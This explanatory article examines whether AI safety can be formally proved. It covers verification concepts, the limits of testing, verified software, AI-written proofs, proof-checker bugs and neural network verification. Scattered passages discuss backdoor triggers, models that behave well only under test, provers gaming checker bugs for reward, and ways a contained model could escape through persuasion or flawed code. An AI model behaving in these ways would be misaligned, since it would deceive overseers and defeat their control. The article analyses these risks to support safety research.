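# Provable safety for AI systems: whether it can be achieved, and what a formal safety specification would have to define

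## What does it mean to prove that an AI system is safe?

Provable safety is an approach to AI safety in which developers supply a mathematical proof that an AI system will stay within stated limits. It grew out of formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that a system, as modelled, meets a precisely stated property in every case the model allows. Engineers already use formal verification on chip designs, aircraft controllers and a few operating-system kernels. Supporters want to use it on AI systems too, including future ones more capable than people. Critics doubt that anyone can define "safe" or describe the world accurately enough for such a proof to be worth much.

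Every safety proof shows that a system A, acting in a model M, satisfies a property φ. System A may be a program, a controller or a whole car. M is a mathematical description of A's surroundings and of how A's actions affect them. φ is the safety specification, a mathematical statement of which behaviours or effects are acceptable. The proof covers only these three objects.

### A robot on four cells

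For example, a cleaning robot might work on a floor of four square cells. Cells 1 and 2 form the top row, with cell 3 below cell 1 and cell 4 below cell 2. Cell 4 is the top of an open staircase, so the safety property φ is "the robot is never in cell 4". The robot starts in cell 1. Its "row controller" is a list of commands meant to move it back and forth along the top row: in cell 1 go right, in cell 2 go left, in cell 3 go up.

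On a dry floor, every command moves the robot one cell in the chosen direction. We can prove φ by listing every cell the robot can reach. It starts in cell 1 and moves to cell 2. From there it goes back to cell 1, which is already on the list, so the list is complete. The robot can reach only cells 1 and 2, so φ holds.

When the floor is wet, the robot may respond to any command by moving as told, staying put, or sliding one cell down if there is no wall in the way. The model includes all of these outcomes as possibilities but assigns them no probabilities.

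| Controller | Robot in cell | Command | Next cell, dry floor | Possible next cells, wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 1 | right | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Row | 2 | left | 1 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Row | 3 | up | 1 | 1, 3 |
| Column | 1 | down | 3 | 1, 3 |
| Column | 3 | up | 1 | 1, 3 |

The same search now finds a route to the stairs, in which the robot moves from cell 1 to cell 2 and then slides into cell 4. Engineers call such a route a counterexample, and it is often the most useful result of a failed verification because it shows them what to fix. In this case, they can use a "column controller" that moves the robot back and forth between cells 1 and 3. With this controller, the robot can reach only those two cells on the wet floor, so φ holds again.

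The list {1, 3} amounts to a proof because it contains the starting cell, leaves out cell 4, and is closed, meaning that every move the model allows from a cell on the list ends in a cell on the list. A robot that starts on the list can never leave it, however long it runs. Computer scientists call such a list an invariant. The robot can take 2¹⁰⁰ routes, about 10³⁰, in 100 moves on the wet floor, and the proof covers all of them but requires checking only two cells and four moves.

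A verifier is a procedure for establishing such a result. It is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. The search above is both, which is easy with four cells, but larger problems usually require a compromise. Suppose a more cautious verifier approves only controllers that keep the robot out of every cell next to cell 4. It is sound, because the robot can only reach cell 4 from a neighboring cell, but incomplete, because it rejects the column controller, which is safe. Now suppose a tester watches the robot for an hour and approves the controller if the robot has not fallen. This test is complete, because it passes every safe controller, but unsound, because it also passes the row controller if the robot happens not to fall during that hour. Soundness is essential for safety, but it is not enough, since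 a verifier that rejected every system would also be sound.

The list {1, 3} can also serve as a proof certificate, an object that a small, trusted program can check without trusting whoever produced it. Four lookups in the table are enough to check the list, whether an engineer found it by search or an AI system suggested it. Much of the hope for provable safety rests on proofs being easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics whose proof checker is 300 lines of Python. They would let an AI system write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

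Even with a short checker, a proof still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for its conclusion to hold in the real world: the specification, model, assumptions, proof checker and hardware. For the robot, this includes the assumptions that the stairs are at cell 4 and that a wet robot slides only downwards. If the robot can also slide to the right, cell 3 leads straight to the stairs, and nothing in the old proof would reveal this. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

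### Why not just test it?

Testing is as good as proof when it covers every possible input and the program keeps no memory between inputs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) considers software that takes three 8-bit integers and three one-bit flags. It has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million, and a modest 32-core computer could try them all within a day. With one more 32-bit integer as input, the same computer would need about 1.8 million years at the paper's rate of 320 tests per second per core.

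When testers cannot try every case, they test a sample and draw a statistical conclusion. Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system with rate λ would survive it at most 5% of the time. This requires e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T must be at least about 3/λ, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with this confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, of testing without a failure.

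Demands of this size are normal in aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, uses an example ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

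Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other is redundancy. If two components each fail once in n uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in n² uses. Dalrymple and colleagues give this calculation as a way for empirical methods to reach stronger bounds. But Butler and Finelli argue that, at the reliability levels in question, experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently, and the n² figure depends on that independence.

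IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its top integrity level. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

The number of hours required is a weaker objection for AI than for aircraft, though. A company that can run a million copies of a chatbot at once would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. But the formula also assumes that the system will meet the same mix of situations in use as it met in testing, and the company could not easily guarantee that. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without intervention. One might conclude that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. Even if conditions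 stay the same, that inference is loose, because a car that fails exactly that often would complete such a run 37% of the time. And if other drivers learn to be more aggressive around self-driving cars, the car will face different traffic from the traffic it was tested in.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, says that formal verification gives formal guarantees, which testing and simulation do not. But it also says that verification scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually can't be written as a formula.

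### The three components of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues coined the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, a reliable upper limit on the probability that it fails to, or, in harder cases, an estimate that converges on such a limit as computation increases.

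In the formal definition, the world model maps each state of the world and action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. Using a set allows for Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which no single probability can be assigned. The specification gives a policy (the rule by which the system chooses its actions) a score between 0 and 1, relative to the world model. The verifier computes that score or finds a range that contains it. A system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies within a permitted set.

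In the wet floor example, suppose the building's manager knows only that the robot slides at most once in a thousand moves. The world model contains every slide probability from 0 to 0.001. The specification scores a controller by its chance of completing a 100-move shift without entering cell 4. Under the row controller, each move has at most a 0.001 chance of a fall. The verifier can add these risks over 100 moves to get at most a 10% chance of falling, so the score is between 0.9 and 1. The column controller scores 1. If the manager requires a score of at least 0.999, only the column controller passes.

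The proof needs all three components. Without a specification, the search lists the reachable cells but gives no way to tell whether that list is acceptable. Without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between the controller's inputs and outputs, for instance that it never issues a command pointing at cell 4. Both controllers obey that rule, but the row controller can still end up on the stairs. Ruling out the fall requires a model of the floor that relates inputs to outcomes. Without a verifier, the manager has to go back to watching the robot for an hour.

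Under the definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, and err on the side of including too much. The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated searches for failures are at levels 4 and 5. The paper considers guarantees strong from level 8, where testers can at least calculate how much of the system's behaviour they have not yet covered. Level 9 provides a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 provides a proof short enough for people to read.

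None of this requires the AI system itself to be understandable. The proof about the column controller is just as valid even if a neural network nobody can interpret wrote the controller. The verifier can also check individual outputs, as part of a gatekeeper that allows a proposed action only if it comes with a valid certificate.

### Correct code, correct behaviour, safe world

Arguments about provable safety often go wrong because "proved safe" can mean at least three things.

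Proving that an AI system is safe can mean proving that its code is correct. For the robot, this is a proof that the compiled program sends "up" to the motors whenever the robot is in cell 3, as the design requires. Butler and Finelli remark that software, unlike hardware, does not wear out; it either meets its specification from the start or does not, and it appears to fail at random only because the inputs from its surroundings vary. But correct code can still carry out a bad plan, as when a robot running a flawless implementation of the row controller goes down the stairs on a wet floor.

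Proving that an AI system is safe can mean proving that its behaviour meets a specification, relative to a model. The search over cells proved this for the column controller, and guaranteed safe AI aims to make claims of this kind.

It can also mean that the world stays safe, that nobody gets hurt. A proof alone cannot establish this. The column controller may keep the robot out of cell 4 while the robot nudges a bucket down the stairs onto someone's head, because φ covers only the robot's position. We also need reasons to believe that the specification captures what people care about and that the model resembles the actual floor. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* found no single concise definition of safety. Their proposals ranged from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit", which is easy to formalise but leaves out most accidents, to "bad things do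 not happen".

### From Turing to the 2024 paper

Program proofs are almost as old as electronic computers. Alan Turing presented *Checking a large routine* on 24 June 1949, at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer in Cambridge. The routine calculates a factorial, the product 1 × 2 × … × n, using only additions. Wiedijk writes in *A large routine* that Turing's three pages already contain the main concepts of the best approach to program verification known today, for which Tony Hoare developed a logic in 1969.

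Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* writes the routine out for Why3, a modern verification tool. The argument has the same structure as the one about the robot. The invariant is that each time the outer loop begins, the variable u equals the factorial of a counter r, and r lies between 0 and n. The loop ends when r reaches n, so u is then the factorial of n. The loop does end, because n − r shrinks on every pass. The conference report printed Turing's paper with several transcription errors, and a corrected version appeared only in 1984.

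Formal methods became a distinct field in the 1980s, and by 2000 automatic solvers were routinely checking chip designs and critical software. At NASA, Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that life-critical computers need rigorous mathematical validation, and that this is tractable only if engineers design the system for it. Neural networks fit that advice badly, because training produces them and nobody lays out their parts with a later proof in mind.

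In 2016, the computer scientist Sanjit Seshia and two co-authors set out a programme for "verified AI". Among other things, they advised specifying the whole system before its learned parts, which Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend. Nobody can define formally what it is to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but "the car does not collide" is a manageable property of the car. Wing (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, made a related case for bringing formal methods to machine learning, and added that the data must be part of what is specified. A traditional proof covers all inputs, but a learned model is supposed to work only on the kinds of data the real world produces. A proof about the model therefore has to state which kinds those are, including data nobody has seen yet. Wing also accepted that "verification of AI systems will be limited to what can be formalized."

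Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, went much further in 2023, calling proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable and hostile AI may find it.

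The first half of this is right as far as it goes. On the four cells, the search either closes without reaching cell 4 or produces a route there, and the same holds for any finite machine. But the theorem promises only that a proof exists. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, and the shortest proof about it could be too long for anyone to find or store. The argument also concerns the computer, or whatever finite model people put around it, and a safety property worth having usually concerns the world outside. (Whether undecidability adds further obstacles is a separate matter.)

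Tegmark and Omohundro's second argument does not depend on Gödel. A system might be safe without a proof, but people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, both of which a capable adversary can manipulate. They consider passing evaluations for known risks necessary but not sufficient.

The 2024 paper brought these strands together. Its 17 authors include Seshia, Wing, Tegmark and Omohundro, and four of the 17 say the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety showed them how similar their agendas were. The paper's claims are also more moderate. It recommends a portfolio of methods, including testing, and acknowledges that approaches other than guaranteed safe AI may also provide quantitative guarantees.

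Testing alone still cannot suffice for very capable systems, and the number of failure-free hours it would require is not the only reason. Random sampling estimates how often a system fails by chance, not how often it fails when an attacker is looking for failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got round its precautions within a day. A developer or intruder can give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who does not know it. A system that can tell a test from real use may behave well only on the test. Powerful AI will also change the conditions in which people use it, so past tests will become a poorer guide over time.

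These are strong reasons to distrust a clean test record but less decisive reasons to trust a proof, because an attacker can also target a proof's assumptions, as the hardware attacks on verified systems showed. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, but argue that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also cite bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory and quantified evidence but a weaker one for formal proof, since civil engineers achieved this with calculation, inspection and generous safety margins.

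## How much of the software around AI can be proved correct?

It is easier to prove things about a program than about a bridge, because a program's text is already precise and its behavior depends mostly on a processor, which engineers built to follow a written description. An AI model depends on a lot of software, including an operating system, compilers, drivers for the graphics chips, libraries that unpack files and images, and servers that pass prompts in and replies out. Until recently, proving even one of these pieces correct took specialists years.

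### Verified software before AI wrote the proofs

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which program may use which memory and devices. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that its C code does what an abstract specification of the kernel requires. This rules out crashes and whole families of memory bugs. Later proofs showed that the kernel keeps programs from reading or altering each other's data without permission. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. The original proof took the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code on trust, and it did not cover the programs that run on top of the kernel.

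CompCert is a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for the processor. A faulty compiler can introduce a bug into a correct program. CompCert's developers used the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, to prove that the instructions CompCert produces behave as the source code does. The proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). They apply only to a subset of C, as astrangeattractor notes in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, and they left out part of the compiler. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with CSmith, which generates random C programs, and found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

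DARPA, the US military's research agency, then funded vehicles built around such components through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Over several years, teams from several companies and universities rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, using seL4 and other verified code. In 2015, professional hackers spent six weeks attacking the helicopter's computers, starting with access to one part of the system, and never reached the flight controls. Much of the helicopter's software, including the part where the hackers started, was still unverified, but the kernel isolated it from everything else. This was only a test, however, and nobody proved a theorem about the helicopter as a whole.

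These projects mostly wrote new software with a proof in mind, as Johnson and Butler had advised. Proving existing software correct looked hopeless. At seL4's rate of about 435 lines of C per person-year, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

### How AI changed the cost of proof

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to reduce this cost sharply. He argued that the things language models often invent do little harm in a proof, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

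Nine months later, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already published a proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote a simplified version of Wiles's argument in the proof assistant Lean in 11 days. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had begun the same task in 2024, and it looked likely to take years.

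Claude's proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, and contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel and produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements, which let each copy see what to prove next. People helped with the mathematics only by occasionally telling the copies which theorem to finish first.

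Lean accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program, a comparator, then confirmed that the theorem Claude had proved was the one stated in Mathlib. This check matters because an ordinary term could easily be defined oddly somewhere in 13 million lines, and the proof would then establish a different theorem.

Fermat's theorem was a favourable case in that its statement fits on one line and nobody disputes what it means. Software rarely comes with a specification that short and clear. Metz reports in the New York Times that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to prove theorems, partly because someone must first write down how the program should behave.

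### From fuzz tests to proofs

Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, found a way to use specifications that developers had already partly written. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

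A fuzz test is a short program that passes arbitrary data to one of the library's functions and fails if the function crashes or breaks a rule that the developers wrote into the test. If h(x) means "the test succeeds on input x", a fuzzer checks h(x₁), h(x₂) and so on for as many inputs as time allows. Claude turned the tests into statements of the form "h(x) is true for every x that meets these conditions" and tried to prove them. According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина, Claude proved that 239 entry points in the libraries would not crash under the stated conditions.

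The proofs are about instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design, rather than source code. Unlike seL4's first proof, they don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they still depend on the description of RISC-V being correct. Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to read them line by line. They were too long for anyone to read that way, since the total given in Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, works out to about 1.5 million lines per library.

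Failed proofs led Claude to bugs that years of testing had missed. One was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression, making the program write outside its allotted memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. There are about 2 to the power of 512 million possible inputs of that length, and testers usually keep fuzzing inputs short because short ones run faster. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. It repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

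These guarantees are much narrower than seL4's. A decoder that returned the same blank image for every file would satisfy a specification that only forbids crashes. The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs with all their library code built in, running in a modelled Linux environment. Most data centres use x86 or Arm processors, so they run different library instructions from the ones Claude verified. Applying the result to those instructions means trusting a compiler again.

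Even so, the change in cost is large, and it shifts the difficulty towards specifications. A later Anthropic experiment gives some idea of how much they matter. Researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs by arguing informally that the code was correct and seeing where the argument failed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the model found eight when it had to work out the intended rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Part of this gap must come from the hint, because knowing which rule a bug breaks also narrows down where to look.

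The software that trains and serves large models is harder to verify than these libraries. Thousands of chips work at once, much of the code runs on graphics processors, and vendors keep some of it secret. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a June 2026 study by RAND, an American research organisation, that examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. The 123 libraries make securing it this way more plausible for the ordinary code that reads files and messages, which attackers often target. They are much weaker evidence about code in which many processors share data, because the proofs excluded even two threads running at once.

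### Proving which model answered

A customer who sends a prompt to an AI company normally cannot tell which model produced the reply. The company might have used a cheaper model, or an intruder might have altered the text. FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, uses cryptography to address this problem.

The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. With each reply, it can then supply a proof that it knows weights with this fingerprint and that the model with these weights gives this reply to this prompt. The customer can check the proof, which cryptographers call a zkSNARK, without seeing the weights. Forging a proof of a false claim should require more computation than any attacker could manage, but it is logically possible, unlike in Lean.

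Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 graphics processor | about 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | about 19 MB |
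| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Preparation | 39 minutes per model, good for about 16 million requests |
| Overhead per graphics processor, compared with running the model normally | about 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

This is fast for the field. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds. But a company that proved every reply would need about 70 extra graphics processors for each one it uses now. Spot checks would be more realistic. If customers could demand proofs for a random one in a thousand of the replies they had already received, the extra cost would be about 7%.

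FlashProve's proofs also apply to a slightly unusual version of the model, which uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks its highest-scoring token. Companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that researchers checked 192 replies produced with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and found that none matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. An honest provider that ran the model in the usual way would therefore fail the strict check. A looser check tolerates such differences but gives weaker assurance.

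A valid proof could still be very useful to regulators and outside evaluators, who need to know that the model they tested is the one the public gets. But it doesn't show whether the reply is safe. For example, FlashProve can prove that a specific model gave instructions for making a poison.

### What can fail when a proof checks

FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that their protocol is sound. They also warn that the three versions of the system (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) may not match. The fast verifier intended for everyday use is a C++ program that has not been proved correct. It has agreed with the slower Lean verifier on every test proof, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that it always will.

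Lean's kernel, the small part of Lean that checks each step of every proof, can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separately written checker, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that is never true and from which any other statement can be proved. The Lean team had a fix an hour after his report, according to the team's account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

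According to the Lean (2026) release notes, the cause was the kernel's incomplete treatment of certain nested data types, which let part of a definition bypass the type checker. A malicious program could exploit this even when users followed the recommended procedure with a comparator. Nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

That last detail weakens a common reassurance. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, commenting on a later proof, points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good defence against accidents, but less so against a prover that searches each checker separately for a weakness.

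AI systems are getting better at this kind of search. In September, the Lean team closed three more routes to a proof of False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. One involved making a 32-bit counter overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. Another produced a false proof that Nanoda accepted. All three needed a deliberately constructed input, so they hardly matter to a mathematician checking her own work. They matter more when developers have trained an AI system to get proofs accepted, because an exploit would earn the same reward as an honest proof. The Fermat proof shows no sign of such an exploit, and the code is public, so anyone can run it through a repaired kernel.

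The stakes are higher for longer proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean said it had full confidence in the proof after checking the code. But the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, told the Associated Press that the journey to real understanding would be "long and difficult" (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). Until people understand the argument, their confidence has to come mainly from the checker and the statement of the theorem.

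A correct kernel can still be given bad information. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a string. When the starting position was extremely large, the function's mathematical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The trick requires an option that makes Lean accept the results of compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean lists this as an extra axiom, so a careful reader would notice it. Claude's proof uses only the standard axioms, so it could not have relied on this trick.

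Bugs can also remain in the parts of a program that nobody has verified. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes having Claude attack lean-zip with about 106 million fuzzing runs. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a tiny malicious file could crash the ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs.

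It also found a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, but it calculated this size with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. For a file with a stated size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, it therefore reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could write past the end of the reserved memory. The proofs about lean-zip had assumed that the runtime was correct.

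This is a good result for verification overall, because the code with proofs withstood a heavy attack. The practical lesson is that a proof should come with a list of everything it takes on trust. The Ethereum Foundation publishes such a list for a proof about software that follows the RISC-V specification. It includes that specification, the tools that translate code into Lean, any later compilation, and the theorem statements themselves. (Whether a specification captures what its writers meant is a large problem of its own.)

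### Containing a model and knowing what it will do

For a company running a powerful model, the most valuable piece of verified infrastructure may be a container that the model cannot break out of. The HACMS hackers were in much the same position as an untrusted AI system, since they controlled one part of the computer and tried to reach the rest. A kernel proved to keep programs apart would block escapes that depend on a kernel bug, and would make the weights harder to steal. Many of the more ambitious plans for guaranteed safe AI would also need verified infrastructure, because a gatekeeper that checks certificates before allowing an action is only useful if nobody can tamper with it.

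But a useful model has to communicate with someone. The kernel enforces rules about which messages may pass, and a permitted message can still do harm. A model could persuade an employee to copy its weights elsewhere, or write a program with a hidden flaw for a customer who then installs it. Neither requires a bug in the container. Overly generous permissions can also allow harm without a bug, because a correct kernel enforces whatever policy it is given.

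Correct infrastructure also doesn't change how the model behaves. The software that runs a model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, using billions of stored weights. A proof that it does this arithmetic correctly is equally valid for a harmless model and for one with a hidden trigger, and in the second case it guarantees that the trigger will work as its maker intended. A proof that rules out hidden triggers would have to be about the weights.

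## What can be proved about a neural network itself?

Anyone with a copy of a neural network's weights can calculate exactly what the network will do with a given input. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total z through a simple function. Verification research mostly uses the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Proving something about many inputs at once is harder.

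A ReLU neuron is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we fix which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and a computer can quickly check whether any input with that on/off pattern breaks the property. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The robot on the wet floor also had a huge number of possible routes, and a list of two cells covered them all. Programmers can often supply an invariant like that because they wrote each line for a reason. Training just adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, so nobody can give a reason for any particular weight. (Undecidability is not the obstacle here, because a network of fixed size always finishes its calculation.)

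### Local robustness

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the problem in its usual form. Given a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs S, the verifier has to show that f(x′) is outside S for every x′ in X. The most common version is local robustness, where X contains every input within distance r of a chosen input x. If x is a photo of a stop sign, X usually contains every image made by changing each pixel value by at most r, and S contains every output that gives the photo a different label.

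Each such proof covers only images close to one photo. A sticker on the sign changes a few pixels a lot and puts the new photo outside X, so the proof can't rule out a hidden trigger that a sticker would activate. *Science of Safe AI* similarly criticizes robustness research in general for mostly studying small, artificial changes to pixels, while cameras on the road have to deal with rain, fog and altered scenes.

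### Interval bounds by hand

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how verifiers work:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose x₁ can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. We want to prove that y stays between −0.3 and 0.3.

The simplest method calculates an interval for each step of the network in turn. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does the difference x₁ − x₂. Both are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives a lowest value of 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and a highest value of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The method can prove only that y is in [−0.4, 0.4], which is not enough.

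But the claim is true. Both neurons are always on, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, and the exact range is [−0.2, 0.2]. The intervals were too wide because the calculation let x₁ differ between the two neurons. To reach 0.4, x₁ would have to be 1.1 in the first neuron and 0.9 in the second.

Interval bounds are sound because the true range always lies inside the calculated one, but this example shows that they are incomplete. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods in this family can make "stupid mistakes" by overestimating ranges but work well in practice.

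### Splitting and tighter bounds

One remedy is to split the range of x₁ in half and check each half separately. If x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.0, the sum and the difference both lie between 0.8 and 1.1, so y is in [−0.3, 0.3]. If x₁ lies between 1.0 and 1.1, the sum and the difference both lie between 0.9 and 1.2, and y is again in [−0.3, 0.3]. Together, the two halves prove the claim. The choice of which range to split matters. If we split the range of x₂ instead, the upper half only shows that y is in [−0.2, 0.4], which is not enough to prove the claim, so we would have to keep splitting.

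Branch-and-bound automates this. The verifier calculates bounds, splits any case it cannot settle, and repeats until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

The other remedy is to track where each number came from. We can write x₁ as 1 + 0.1a and x₂ as 0.1b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. The neurons then receive 1 + 0.1a + 0.1b and 1 + 0.1a − 0.1b. When we subtract the second from the first, the shared terms cancel and leave 0.2b, which gives the exact range without splitting. A set written this way is a zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes zonotopes as a good compromise between speed and precision.

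This worked perfectly because both neurons were stable, meaning each was on for every allowed input. If a neuron's total z can instead be anywhere from −1 to 1, its output follows a bent line, which the verifier has to enclose between straight lines. The best straight upper bound is (z + 1)/2, which allows an output of 0.5 at z = 0, where the real output is 0. Errors like this can grow from layer to layer.

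The lower bound can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, searches for good slopes and then splits unstable neurons into an "on" case and an "off" case. The neuron is linear in each case, but every split can double the number of cases. For ReLU networks, this kind of search is complete given unlimited time.

### From days to seconds

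In 2017, Guy Katz and four colleagues published Reluplex, one of the first verifiers to handle ReLU networks of practical interest. It adapted the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, to split a neuron into two cases only when necessary.

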